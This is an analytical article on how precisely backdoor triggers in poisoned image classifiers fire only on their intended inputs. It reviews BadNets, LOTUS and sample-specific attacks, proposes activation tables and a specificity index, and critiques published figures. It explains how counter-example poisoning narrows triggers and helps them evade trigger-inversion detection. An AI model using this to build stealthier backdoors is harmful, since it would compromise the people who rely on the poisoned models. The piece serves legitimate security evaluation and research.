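# Trigger Specificity in Backdoor Attacks: Does a Trigger Activate Only What It Was Meant To?

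## Backdoor triggers and the ways they can fire off target

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The finished model handles ordinary inputs well, but it gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a pattern the attacker picked beforehand, called the trigger. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Their triggers can be a few bright pixels, a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses or a faint distortion of the whole picture.

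Attackers usually intend a trigger to work on certain inputs, which may be all pictures or only pictures of one person. Trigger specificity is the degree to which the trigger works only on those inputs and produces only the class the attacker trained it to produce. Often, a trigger trained for one kind of input also works on many others.

### One bright pixel

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worked with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They took a random sample of the training images, lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each, and changed the labels. In one version of the experiment, a 7 with the lit pixel went into the training set as a 2. (They had checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so the pixel could not turn up by accident.)

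Training adjusts a network's weights to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, whether or not the labels are correct. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write the quantity that training minimises as the error over the clean images plus the same error over the poisoned ones. A plain 7 is labelled 7, but a 7 with the pixel is labelled 2. Only the pixel can account for the difference, so the network learns to respond to it.

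The class that the attacker wants the model to output, here the 2, is the target class. If the attacker wants to misclassify the inputs of one class only, here the 7s, that class is the victim class. Two numbers then describe how well the attack went. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying the intended trigger that the model assigns to the target class:

ASR = (triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class) ÷ (all triggered test inputs)

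Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without any trigger. It has to stay high, or a buyer who tests the model on ordinary images would notice a problem. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of victim and target digit. The error on images with the pixel, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The attack success rate does not cover a 3 with the same pixel lit, because the attack was aimed at 7s, and clean accuracy does not cover it because the image has a trigger on it. The paper's road-sign experiment has the same gap. The network had to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart, and with a sticker the size of a Post-it note, it classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. The results include no rate for warning signs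 with the sticker on them. An off-target success rate would fill this gap by measuring the share of inputs that a trigger sends to a target class although it was not supposed to work on them.

### How far a trigger should reach

Whether a trigger's success counts as off target depends on which inputs the attacker meant it to work on. The broadest kind of trigger is meant to work on any input. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) call such triggers class-agnostic in their review of the field, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, and note that most attacks and defences deal with them.

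A class-specific trigger is meant to work only on certain classes, and in the simplest case on a single victim class. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies a crooked system administrator as the chief executive when he shows the trigger. The system still identifies other employees correctly when they show it.

An attacker can also divide the victim class into partitions and give each its own trigger, as Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2024) did in *LOTUS*. A partition might be one species within the class "bird", or a cluster of cat pictures that share features no human could name.

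Some backdoor attacks use triggers so narrow that each is meant to work on only one input. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network, a generator, to produce a separate trigger for each image. Their definition explicitly requires the classifier to still label image B correctly when the trigger for image A is applied to it.

A trigger's scope matters to both attackers and defenders because it affects whether trigger inversion can find the trigger. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that sends many clean inputs to one class, and a trigger that works on every input is such a pattern. A trigger meant to work only on certain inputs may evade this search, but it remains vulnerable if it also works on others.

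### Several triggers in one model

An attacker can plant more than one trigger in a model, and several attackers may poison the same data without knowing of each other. In the simplest case, all the triggers have the same target class. Li, He and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* by planting ten different triggers in one model, each on its own 1% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ten triggers worked alongside each other, with an average success rate of 98.5%.

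An attacker can also use different triggers for different target classes. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, give the example of a company that uses face recognition on its office doors. An intruder who wants to enter several managers' offices has to be recognized as each of them, so he needs at least one trigger per manager. Their attack assigns M triggers to each of N target classes. Any one of the M triggers is enough to produce its class, so the attacker can use another if a defender destroys one. In a road sign classifier, the same stop sign can be classified as "No Entry", "Keep Right" or "Straight Ahead", depending on the trigger on it.

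Hou and colleagues contrast their M-to-N design with an older one, N-to-One, in which the backdoor is designed to activate only when all the triggers are present. If a single patch sends an image to the target class, that is therefore a leak in N-to-One, though it counts as a success in M-to-N.

### Five ways to miss

Nguyen and Tran tested whether a backdoor fires on the wrong trigger by putting one image's trigger on another image and measuring how often the classifier still labeled the second image correctly. This cross-trigger accuracy was 88.16% on CIFAR-10, against 94.65% for the same images with no trigger. At most 11.84% of the images were therefore misclassified as the target class, and some of those errors would have happened without a trigger. On GTSRB, a collection of German road signs, cross-trigger accuracy was 96.80%, against 99.27% without triggers. These leak rates are low,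 but the training included images with mismatched triggers and correct labels specifically to prevent such leaks.

A trigger meant for one class can also work on others. Tang and colleagues took 200 images of one kind of sign from GTSRB (0.5% of the training set), pasted a box on each and mislabeled them as the target class. The box then made the network classify 99.6% of signs of that kind as the target, but it did the same to 54.6% of images across all 43 classes, even though no training image from the other 42 had carried the box. When they pasted the box onto random images that belonged to none of the classes, 98.7% were classified as the target. The network had evidently learned to respond to the box largely regardless of the sign underneath.

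A model that handles each trigger correctly may still mishandle several at once. Cheng and colleagues designed a backdoor to activate only when the right trigger appeared alone, and trained the model to ignore each wrong trigger. Images with the right trigger and two wrong ones could still be classified as the target 100% of the time. A model trained on a combination of triggers can also respond to just one of them. Li and colleagues blended four triggers into one and trained the model on the blend. One of the four, a photographic colour filter, activated the backdoor by itself on 52.86% of images after the rate had settled, down from 96.70% earlier in training.

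When a backdoor attack has several target classes, a trigger can also produce the class that belongs to another trigger. Some figures from Li and colleagues suggest that this happens. In one of their settings, each of ten triggers was assigned a target class at random. Eight of them had an average success rate of about 96%, which could hardly happen unless each produced its own class. The other two succeeded only 51.61% and 41.76% of the time. These two are very similar, since one is a small checkerboard and the other is an adversarially perturbed version of it. If the network could not distinguish them at all, and answered either one with the first target on some share of the images and the second target on the rest, their success rates would add up to 100%. They add up to 93%. The rates do not show which class the failed images were assigned, so this evidence is circumstantial, but confusion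 between the two triggers seems the natural explanation.

Finally, a pattern that nobody planted may work as a trigger. Li and colleagues also added their triggers to a model one after another and tested the whole set at each stage. After they added the second, the checkerboard, three patterns from further down the list already had success rates of 100%. According to the planting order in the paper, the model had not yet trained on any of the three. Something similar can happen in a model without a backdoor. An attacker can compute a universal adversarial patch for many clean models, which is a pattern that fools the model on most inputs. Gao and colleagues describe such a patch as a kind of "ghost" backdoor. They add that it usually succeeds much less often than a planted trigger, and that the attacker cannot choose what it looks like because the model determines that.

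### Shared targets and different targets

Li and colleagues also tested the two checkerboards in the setting where all ten triggers share one target, and measured success rates of 100.00% and 99.75%. These rates cannot show whether the networks also confused the two patterns in this setting, because both patterns had the same target.

Most results on trigger specificity depend on this point. Suppose the attacker wants the digit network to predict 2 when a slanted 7 has a bright square in the corner or an upright 7 has a bright cross there, and to read the digit otherwise. A cruder rule, which predicts 2 for any bright shape in the corner and otherwise reads the digit, also fits the poisoned training set without error, because every image with a shape in the corner is labelled 2 and every other image has its true label. The labels therefore don't favour the intended rule, and the crude one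 is presumably easier to learn. Cheng and colleagues give this explanation for the behaviour of their own models, which after ordinary poisoning predicted the target class whenever any trigger was present, whether or not it matched the image.

If the cross has a different target, say class 5, the crude rule no longer fits the training data. It assigns every bright shape to a single class, so if squares and crosses are equally common, it gets at least half of the triggered training images wrong. The model can reduce this error during training only by learning to tell squares from crosses.

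Giving each trigger a different target forces the network to tell the triggers apart, but not to check which digit a trigger is on. A network that labels every image with a square as 2 and every image with a cross as 5 fits the new labels perfectly, and it will do this to 3s and 8s as readily as to 7s. To make the network look at the digit, the labels have to depend on the digit. Gu and colleagues tested this by using a lit pixel to turn each digit into the next one up, so that a 3 with the pixel was labelled 4. A network that noticed only the pixel could not have got these labels right. Their network had an average error of 0.56% on the images with the pixel, so a plain network can learn to use the trigger and the picture together when the labels require it.

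An attacker who wants narrow triggers and a single shared target has to supply the missing contrast some other way, usually by adding counter-examples, which are training images that carry a wrong trigger but keep their correct label. For example, an upright 7 with a square in the corner keeps the label 7. This makes the crude rule wrong, at least for that combination. Nguyen and Tran, Tang and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues all rely on some version of this method.

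The meaning of a high off-target rate therefore depends on how the model was trained. If the triggers share a target class and the training set had no counter-examples, the network could fit the labels without distinguishing the triggers, though it might have learned to do so easily if the labels had required it. A trigger that produces another trigger's class when their targets differ shows that the network failed to learn a distinction the labels did require.

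## Stamping every trigger on every group of inputs

Attack success rate and clean accuracy both leave out images that carry the wrong trigger, so finding a leak requires a wider test. The tester puts each trigger on every kind of input, including inputs outside its intended scope, and counts how often the model predicts the target class. The results go in an activation table with one row per trigger or combination of triggers and one column per group of inputs. Each cell holds the share of that group that the model assigned to the target class.

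### Filling in the table

The test needs held-out inputs, which the model never saw in training. A network can memorise training images and their labels, so testing on those images could make a trigger look more specific than it is, especially if some of them served as counter-examples. The network might memorise the correct label for one airplane with a wrong patch but still misclassify another airplane with the same patch.

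The tester groups the inputs according to the trigger's intended scope. Each class gets a column if the trigger is meant to work on one class, and each partition gets a column if the victim class is partitioned. The tester leaves out images that belong to the target class, because the model should assign them to that class with or without a trigger.

Every trigger then goes onto every input in every group, first alone and then in combination with the others. With n triggers there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to put at least one of them on an image, so four triggers make 15 rows and ten triggers make 1,023. For each row and column the tester works out an activation rate:

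activation rate of trigger t on group g = (inputs in g that the model assigns to the target class when they carry t) ÷ (all inputs in g)

The last step is to run the same inputs through the model without any trigger and subtract the result. Suppose the target class is "truck", and the model mistakes 3% of plain airplanes for trucks and 10% of airplanes with a wrong patch. The patch then accounts for only 7 percentage points. (Strictly speaking this is a net figure, since a patch can also push an image out of the target class.)

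When the triggers have different target classes, the tester keeps a separate count for each target. Such counts would have shown directly how often images with one of the two similar checkerboards that Li and colleagues planted were classified as the other's target.

Testing one trigger on even two groups of inputs can be informative. Tang and colleagues trained a model on data that was 2% mislabelled, triggered images of the victim class and 0.1% counter-examples. The model then classified 97% of triggered images from the victim class as the target class, and 12.1% of triggered images from the other classes. The second figure is an average over many classes, so testing each class separately might show that the trigger works far more often on one of them than on the rest.

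Grouping can also reveal differences the attacker didn't plan. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* tests Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have many more training images than others. In one setting, with a common class as the target, the attack succeeded on 89.15% of images from common classes, 64.06% from rare classes and 79.64% from the classes in between, for an overall rate of 74.83%. The attack was meant to work on all classes, so none of these numbers is a leak, but an average over groups can hide a leak in the same way it hides these differences.

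### LOTUS and its four airplane partitions

LOTUS, an attack by Cheng and colleagues, suits this kind of table because it gives each partition of the victim class its own trigger. The main experiments use four partitions and one shared target class, and each trigger is a single-coloured polygon at the side or in a corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, the victim class is "airplane" and the target is "truck". The model should classify an airplane from the first partition as a truck when it carries the first trigger, but still as an airplane when it carries the second trigger or both. The counter-examples in training carried a wrong trigger, either alone or with the right one.

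Filling in a column requires knowing which partition a new airplane picture belongs to. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the victim class merges several similar classes, so the original classes can serve as the partitions. For the other datasets, Cheng and colleagues clustered the pictures using features from a network pretrained on other data. They then trained a second classifier, the surrogate model, to recognise the clusters and used it to assign unseen pictures to partitions.

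The partition labels in the table therefore come from a neural network. If the surrogate places a borderline airplane in the first partition but the backdoored model places it in the fourth, the fourth trigger will work on it and the table will record a leak. Some of the off-target activation in LOTUS may come from such disagreements. The two models with ready-made partitions leak relatively little, at 1.79% and 2.14%, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to classes that are naturally easy to separate. But one of the models with clustered partitions leaks about as little, at 2.16%.

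Across twelve combinations of dataset, network and partitioning method, the right trigger succeeded on 89.0% to 96.5% of images, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.07 percentage points. The average success rate for the wrong triggers and combinations, which Cheng and colleagues call ASR-other, was between 1.79% and 6.87%. The highest value comes from CelebA, a dataset of faces, where the backdoored model misclassifies about a fifth of clean images. Without a clean baseline, we can't tell how much of the 6.87% is ordinary error.

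The paper also reports a standard deviation for each ASR-other, between 12.57 and 21.38 percentage points. These are several times as large as the averages, which suggests that most of the values are close to zero and a few are high. It is hard to conclude more, because it is unclear which values the standard deviations were calculated from. For rates between 0% and 100% with an average of m%, the standard deviation can be at most √(m(100 − m)), which happens when every value is either 0 or 100. One row, 4.80% ± 21.38%, is exactly at this maximum, as if each image had entered the calculation separately as a hit or a miss. Two other rows are above the maximum. Their averages of 2.16% and 2.14% allow a standard deviation of at most about 14.5 points, but the printed values are 19.34 and 16.53, so there is an error in either the calculation or the table.

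Cheng and colleagues also put triggers on images from other classes. Each image received the trigger of "its" partition, so only the class was wrong. The attack success rate on these images, ASR-other-label, was 14.37% on CIFAR-10, 11.23% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes), 12.22% on restricted ImageNet and 19.67% on CelebA. They describe this as high label specificity, but on CelebA the trigger still succeeded about a fifth as often on the wrong people as on the right ones (92.33%).

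The CIFAR-10 figure could be much too high, because the paper defines "other classes" as all classes except the victim, which includes the target. If the test images included trucks, the model would have correctly classified nearly all of them, and each would have counted as a successful attack. Trucks make up one ninth of the non-airplane images, so they could account for about 11 of the 14.37 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the target is only one of 99 other classes and could account for at most about 1 point of the 11.23%. The triggers do work on other classes, but how often they do so on CIFAR-10 is uncertain.

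### Sixty cells

Cheng and colleagues published the full 15-row, four-column activation table for one of their models, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The rates below are percentages, and the last row summarizes the eleven combinations.

| Trigger on the image | Partition 1 | Partition 2 | Partition 3 | Partition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 92.4 | 15.4 | 12.7 | 23.9 |
| Trigger 2 | 14.3 | 93.1 | 22.7 | 9.0 |
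| Trigger 3 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 90.4 | 1.7 |
| Trigger 4 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 10.5 | 90.0 |
| Two or more triggers | 0.0 | 0.0–0.4 | 0.0–0.4 | 0.0 |

The four intended cells, on the diagonal, average 91.5%. The twelve cells with a single wrong trigger average 14.15%, and the highest is trigger 4 on partition 1, at 26.9%. The remaining 44 cells, which hold combinations of triggers, average 0.02%.

In the text of the paper, Cheng and colleagues summarise all the off-target cells with an average of 3.04%. The arithmetic is correct, since (12 × 14.15 + 44 × 0.02) ÷ 56 comes to about 3.04. But no cell in the table looks anything like 3%, apart perhaps from the 1.7% of trigger 3 on partition 4. A single wrong trigger works on about one airplane in seven, and a combination almost never works. The combinations dominate the average simply because there are so many of them. (In a separate table Cheng and colleagues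 do report the 14.15% and the 0.02% next to each other.)

The averages also hide differences between the triggers. Trigger 3 works on an average of 5.0% of the airplanes in the three partitions it does not belong to, while trigger 4 works on 18.9%. The leak between two partitions can also be stronger in one direction. Trigger 2 works on 22.7% of partition 3, but trigger 3 works on 6.6% of partition 2. Presumably the patches themselves matter too, since blurred borders between partitions might alone be expected to produce closer rates, like those for the first and fourth partitions (23.9% and 26.9%).

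The 14.37% rate for other classes is practically equal to the 14.15% rate for single wrong triggers (before any correction for trucks). Both rates come from images with one trigger each. The paper's main results give an ASR-other of 4.39% for this kind of network, but that figure isn't a proper comparison because it also includes combinations of triggers.

The table has no row for airplanes without a trigger, so it doesn't show how often the model mistakes a plain airplane for a truck. That rate is probably low, since the model classifies 94.71% of all clean images correctly. The last row, for airplanes with two triggers, is not a reliable substitute, because the model trained on such images with the label "airplane", and that training may explain their near-zero rates.

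### One number for the whole table

The Trigger Specificity Index (TSI) condenses an activation table into a ratio:

TSI = mean on-target rate ÷ mean off-target rate

A TSI of 1 means the triggers work just as well where they shouldn't as where they should. Higher values mean greater specificity, and there is no upper limit. The LOTUS attack without its counter-examples has a TSI of about 1.01.

For the 60-cell table, the TSI depends on which cells count as off target. It is 91.5 ÷ 14.15, or about 6.5, with single wrong triggers only, and 91.5 ÷ 3.04, or about 30, with all 56 off-target cells. With only the combinations, it is roughly 5,000. All three values describe the same model, so a TSI means little without a list of the cells used to calculate it.

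The choice matters more as the number of triggers grows. A LOTUS model with eight partitions would have 56 cells with single wrong triggers and 1,976 with combinations. If a single wrong trigger still worked 14.15% of the time and a combination 0.02% of the time, the pooled off-target mean would drop to about 0.4% and the TSI would rise above 200, even though no trigger had become more specific.

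The TSI is also unstable when the off-target rate is very small. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and the spacing of the percentages in the table is consistent with partitions of about 220 to 290 airplanes, so a rate of 0.4% would be a single image. The TSI of 5,000 for the combinations would then depend on two misclassified airplanes in about 11,000 tests. With one fewer it would double, and with none it would be undefined. Subtracting a clean baseline can also change the ratio drastically. On-target and off-target rates of 90% and 3% give a TSI of 30, but subtracting a baseline of 2% from both raises it to 88.

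Because TSI is a ratio, it also doesn't show how high the rates are. A trigger that works on 30% of its intended inputs and 1% of others has the same TSI as one that works on 90% and 3%, though the second is a far more effective attack and misfires three times as often. For a defender, the difference between 1% and 3% may matter more than the index.

Plain success rates are also hard to compare when attacks differ in scope. The long-tailed study left LOTUS out of its main comparison because a LOTUS trigger works only on part of one class, while the triggers in the study were meant for every input. The LOTUS success rate is an average over airplanes with matching triggers, while the study's rates are averages over all inputs. The study treats the two as not directly comparable, which seems right because a high rate on a narrow set of inputs doesn't show the same thing as a high rate on all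 inputs.

### When every image has its own trigger

A full activation table for Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack would need a row for every image. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would give almost 100 million pairs of image and trigger. Their cross-trigger test uses a sample of these, pairing each test image with the trigger of one other image chosen at random.

On MNIST, cross-trigger accuracy was 95.25%, compared with 99.54% without triggers. The network made about ten times as many errors with a foreign trigger on the image as without one, although the drop in accuracy looks modest, as it did on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

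The backdoor may not have fired on all of these images. A trigger alters part of the picture, and that alone can make the model classify a cat as a dog. In the cross-trigger test, this counts as an error, and so does classifying a cat as an airplane, the target class on CIFAR-10, but only the airplane error is backdoor activation.

Accuracy can also miss activations. A foreign trigger on an airplane may well activate the backdoor, but the resulting output, "airplane", is correct. If the test covers all ten classes, a tenth of the images can therefore never reveal a misfire. The 11.84% of CIFAR-10 images with wrong answers would then correspond to 13.2% of the non-airplane images. The backdoor could have caused at most that share to be classified as airplanes, and possibly none, since every error could be a cat mistaken for a dog. The difference from clean accuracy, 6.49 percentage points,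 does not settle the matter either, because it does not count images that the network would have got wrong anyway but now gets wrong because of the trigger.

In one experiment, the lost accuracy fairly clearly came from a backdoor that fires on any trigger. When Nguyen and Tran trained a CIFAR-10 model without counter-examples, its cross-trigger accuracy dropped to about 10%, while it did as well as before on clean images and on images with their own triggers. A model that classifies every image with a trigger as an airplane would score 10%, because one image in ten is an airplane. But a model that guesses would also score 10%. Another of their models, for which the generator produced the same pattern for every image, never learned the task and scored 10% on all three tests. The other two tests were therefore needed to distinguish a backdoor that fires on any trigger from a network that had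 not learned the task.

Nguyen and Tran also tried an attack in which each class's target is the next class. Every image's target then differs from its true class, so every misfire counts as an error. Cross-trigger accuracy was 94.34% on MNIST, 89.40% on CIFAR-10 and 94.29% on GTSRB, so triggers made for other images set off the CIFAR-10 backdoor on at most 10.60% of images.

The tester can avoid this guesswork by counting how often the model outputs the target class. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) did this for triggers made of faint noise over the whole picture. A trigger from another image, chosen at random, worked 23.3% of the time on a 200-class portion of ImageNet. On the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M, it worked 98.1% of the time, almost as often as the image's own trigger (100%).

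They suggest that what the network learned about the triggers generalises better from one face to another because faces have similar features. The way they made the triggers may also contribute, because an encoder hides the same short string in every picture and only the noise that carries it differs. A network that detects the string does not need to check whether the noise belongs to the picture.

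The attack is sample-specific by its own definition, which requires only that no two images have the same trigger. Nguyen and Tran's definition also requires that a trigger not work on other images. The face-recognition model meets the first definition but fails the second almost completely. At the other extreme, *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) reports that triggers made for other images succeed at most 2% of the time in every case tested. The term "sample-specific" alone therefore gives little idea of how often a trigger will work on the wrong image.

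In the 2020 experiments, a baseline network trained on clean data had a success rate of 0.0% on ImageNet and 0.1% on the faces, so the backdoor accounts for almost all of the 23.3% and the 98.1%. The baseline rates also show that the test left out target-class images. Including them would have raised the clean network's rate to about 0.5% on ImageNet, which has 200 classes here, and to about 1% on the faces, which have 100.

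Testing a clean network on triggered images shows whether the pattern can cause the error without any poisoning, perhaps because it resembles the target class. Another baseline is to test the backdoored model on clean images, which shows how often it outputs the target class without any pattern. Only this second test would reveal whether poisoning has made the model slightly biased toward the target class.

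### What has to accompany the numbers

A table of individual cells is more informative than an average, because readers can calculate any average they like from it. In *LOTUS*, for example, the average of 3.04% does not show that the worst cell is 26.9%. Pointing out the worst cell in a large table is still useful, because a defender searching for a trigger needs only one that works.

Some researchers routinely report results for each partial trigger. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) studies models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. One of its backdoors requires a certain state of the robot, something in the camera image and a phrase in the instruction, all at the same time. The metrics include separate success rates for the full trigger, each of the three parts alone and each of the three pairs, so readers can see whether, for example, the phrase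 alone is enough.

The rate in each cell is also uncertain because it comes from a limited number of inputs. If partition 1 has about 220 airplanes, a rate of 26.9% is about 60 of them, and a fresh sample of airplanes could plausibly give a rate from 21% to 33%. Similarly, a cell with no hits among 220 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

These margins cover only the choice of test images. A second model trained in the same way, with different random starting weights, may have a different table. Measuring that difference requires training several models, however many test images are used. The figures in *LOTUS* give some idea of how large the difference could be. The main results list a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.71%, a success rate of 94.30% and an off-target average of 4.39%. The 60-cell table seems to belong to the same model, since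 the dataset, partitioning method and clean accuracy are identical, but its success rate is 91.40% and its off-target average is 3.04%. A third table gives a success rate of 93.80% for a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10.

Perhaps these are separate training runs, or perhaps the test images differed. The discrepancies don't affect the main finding, but they are larger than some of the differences a reader might want to interpret. For example, the two clustering methods that Cheng and colleagues tried on this network have off-target averages of 4.39% and 4.80%. That 0.41-point gap is less than a third of the gap between the two figures for what looks like the same model.

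Cheng and colleagues knew which triggers to test because they had planted them. A defender who receives a suspicious model has to reconstruct the triggers first. *UMD* (2023), a detection method for backdoors that can have several victim and target classes, does this for every ordered pair of classes. For the pair "cat to dog", it searches for a small change that makes the model classify cats as dogs. It then applies this change to the victim class of another pair, such as "ship to truck", and estimates how many ships the model now classifies as trucks. Ten classes make 90 pairs and 8,010 such cross-tests. The resulting activation table covers the reconstructed triggers, and it describes the planted ones only to the extent that the search found something close to them.

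In either case, the table covers only the patterns someone tested. A colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels consists of 27 numbers between 0 and 255, so there are about 10⁶⁵ possible patches for a single position in the image, far too many to give each a row. A model can have near-zero rates in every off-target cell and still classify airplanes as trucks when they carry an untested patch.

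## Training experiments on what confines a trigger

To find out why a trigger leaks, researchers have to train the same attack in several ways and compare the results, because an activation table only describes a finished model. Triggers may leak because nothing in training penalises the crude rule "any trigger means the target class". If so, adding counter-examples should make them narrower, though perhaps only in the ways the counter-examples cover. Cheng and colleagues tested this with LOTUS, their attack that uses a separate trigger for each partition of the victim class.

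### One attack, three training sets

They trained a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 in three ways that differed only in the poisoned training images. They again used airplanes as the victim class, trucks as the target and four partitions.

Ordinary poisoning trains the network only on clean images and on airplanes that carry their own partition's trigger and the label "truck", so the network never sees an airplane with a wrong trigger. In the second version, Cheng and colleagues added airplanes with one wrong trigger and the label "airplane". In the third, they also added airplanes with both the right trigger and a wrong one, again labelled "airplane". The success rates below are percentages.

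| Counter-examples in training | Right trigger | One wrong trigger | Two or more triggers | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.80 | 97.86 | 97.88 | 94.79 |
| One wrong trigger | 94.20 | 18.95 | 73.88 | 94.47 |
| One wrong trigger, and right trigger plus a wrong one | 91.40 | 14.15 | 0.02 | 94.71 |

Without counter-examples, the partitions made almost no difference. The right trigger did best or tied for best in every partition, but its lead over the weakest wrong trigger was never more than 3.5 percentage points, or about ten airplanes. The network may have learned the partitions slightly, but it classified nearly every airplane with a patch as a truck.

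Counter-examples with one wrong trigger cut the success of single wrong triggers from 97.86% to 18.95%. They reduced the success of combinations much less, to 73.88%. Cheng and colleagues published all 60 cells for this model too, and in the 28 cells where the combination includes the right trigger, the average is 91.6%, almost as high as for the right trigger alone. No training image had required the network to treat a wrong trigger as canceling the right one, and it had not learned to do so.

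The other 16 cells hold combinations of only wrong triggers. They average 42.9%, more than twice the rate for a single wrong trigger. On the first partition, for example, trigger 3 worked on 9.9% of airplanes and trigger 4 on 38.1%, but the two together worked on 95.5%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the network treats a wrong trigger as noise. This would explain why a wrong trigger doesn't stop the right one from working, but not why two patches that mostly fail alone should be so effective together. Evidence from the patches seems to accumulate in some cells but not in others. On the second partition, triggers 1 and 4 worked on 20.8% and 22.0% of images separately, and on 18.5% when combined.

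Adding counter-examples that paired the right trigger with a wrong one almost eliminated activations by combined triggers, including many combinations the network had never trained on. Of the 44 combination cells, 12 pair the right trigger with a single wrong one, like the counter-examples. The other 32 contain two wrong triggers, or three or four triggers at once, and the activation rate is 0.0% in every one, over about 8,000 tests.

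The network could produce this result by following a simple rule of answering "airplane" whenever there is more than one patch. The rule fits the training data, because every possible pair of triggers occurs there on some partition, always with that label. The network can also apply it without examining the airplane. To reject a single wrong trigger, it has to recognise which partition the airplane belongs to. That is presumably much harder, which may be why single wrong triggers still worked 14.15% of the time.

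The counter-examples almost certainly caused the large differences in the table, since nothing else changed. Cheng and colleagues report only one model for each version, but chance variation between training runs could hardly explain the drops from 97.86% to 18.95% and from 73.88% to 0.02%. It could easily explain the smaller drop from 18.95% to 14.15%. The right trigger's rate also fell by 2.8 points at that step, so the network may have become slightly less likely to answer "truck" in general. The comparison covers only one dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, so it doesn't show whether the rates would be similar for larger images.

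Clean accuracy varied by only 0.32 points across the three models, but specificity lowered the right trigger's success rate from 98.80% to 91.40%. In a separate experiment on another kind of network, Cheng and colleagues gave the counter-examples slightly less weight in training, and the right trigger's success rate rose from 93.80% to 98.20%. They do not report how much more often the wrong triggers activated the backdoor in that version.

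### Counting the wrong triggers

Confining a LOTUS trigger directly would require training to penalise every combination of triggers except the correct trigger alone. With n partitions and one trigger for each, every partition has 2ⁿ − 2 wrong combinations, or 14 with four partitions and 65,534 with sixteen. Cheng and colleagues point out that adding images for all of them would slow training and unbalance the dataset.

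They therefore penalise only single wrong triggers and pairs that include the right one. For an image x from partition i, with Tᵢ as the right trigger, the penalty is:

penalty for partition i = sum over all j ≠ i of [ error(x + Tⱼ, victim class) + error(x + Tᵢ + Tⱼ, victim class) ]

Each error term measures how far the model's output is from the victim class when x carries the triggers shown. Each of the n − 1 wrong triggers appears once alone and once with the right trigger, so the sum has 2n − 2 terms. The paper gives this as the number of combinations the method needs, growing linearly with n, which is correct for one partition. Over all n partitions the total is 2n(n − 1), which grows with the square of n. It comes to 24 for four partitions and 480 for sixteen, far fewer than the 1,048,544 that full coverage of sixteen partitions would require.

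The full objective also has a term for images from other classes. When these images carry a trigger, the term penalises any answer except their true class. The leaks to other classes therefore occurred despite this penalty.

### Partitions the network can recognise

Counter-examples work only if the network can learn the distinction they mark. In LOTUS, the surrogate model that learns the clusters has the same architecture as the network under attack, so the network should be able to learn partitions that the surrogate can separate.

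When Cheng and colleagues left out the surrogate and used the clusters directly, the average success rate of wrong triggers and combinations (ASR-other) rose from 4.39% to 19.01%, and the right trigger's success rate fell from 94.30% to 84.40%. ASR-other rose similarly with a second clustering method, from 4.80% to 20.51%. They conclude that the network had trouble learning the original clusters.

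The 19.01% average may understate the failure. Single wrong triggers fill only 12 of the 56 off-target cells. If the combinations still almost never worked, the single wrong triggers would have to succeed about 89% of the time to produce that average, slightly more often than the right trigger did, and the network would have learned nothing useful about the partitions. If the combinations sometimes worked too, the single wrong triggers could have succeeded much less often. The published average is consistent with either case.

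The number of training images matters too. With 1,000 images per partition, the right trigger worked 93.90% of the time and ASR-other was 5.65%. With 50, the figures were 79.40% and 8.64%. In between, ASR-other was 5.77% with 250 images and peaked at 9.46% with 100. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.74% to 89.46%, so some of the extra off-target hits with few images may be ordinary misclassifications.

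Several of the paper's experiments include what appears to be the same standard setup, but its ASR-other varies between them, with values of 3.04%, 4.39%, 4.65% and 5.65%. A gap of 2 points between two versions could therefore be chance. The results for different patch sizes all lie within that range, as do those for different pretrained networks, and logos leaked as much as plain patches.

Filters that change the colours of the whole image had an ASR-other of 6.90%, against 4.65% for patches in the same experiment. The right trigger also worked slightly less often, at 89.10% against 91.40%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overlap, because two filters change the same pixels, while two patches can sit in different corners. An image with both filters therefore carries a mixture that may be harder to distinguish from either filter alone. The explanation is reasonable, but the difference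 could be due to chance.

The leak rates do not depend heavily on the choice of airplanes and trucks. With four other pairs of victim and target class, ASR-other was between 3.64% and 6.38%. Cheng and colleagues also extended the attack to images from every class by dividing CIFAR-10 into five partitions of two classes each. The right trigger then worked 95.99% of the time, and ASR-other was 5.94%. Less leakage might be expected here than with clusters of similar airplanes, because the network has to distinguish the ten classes anyway. It is hard to say whether the partitions were easier to learn, because the average again pools single triggers with combinations.

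They report similar results for up to 16 partitions, with high success for the right trigger and low ASR-other. The ASR-other figures are weak evidence if they cover all the wrong patterns, because with 16 partitions, each partition has 65,534 wrong patterns and only 15 of them are single triggers.

### Keeping a trigger to one class

Tang and colleagues tested a trigger meant for one class of road sign in GTSRB, varying both the poisoned images and the counter-examples.

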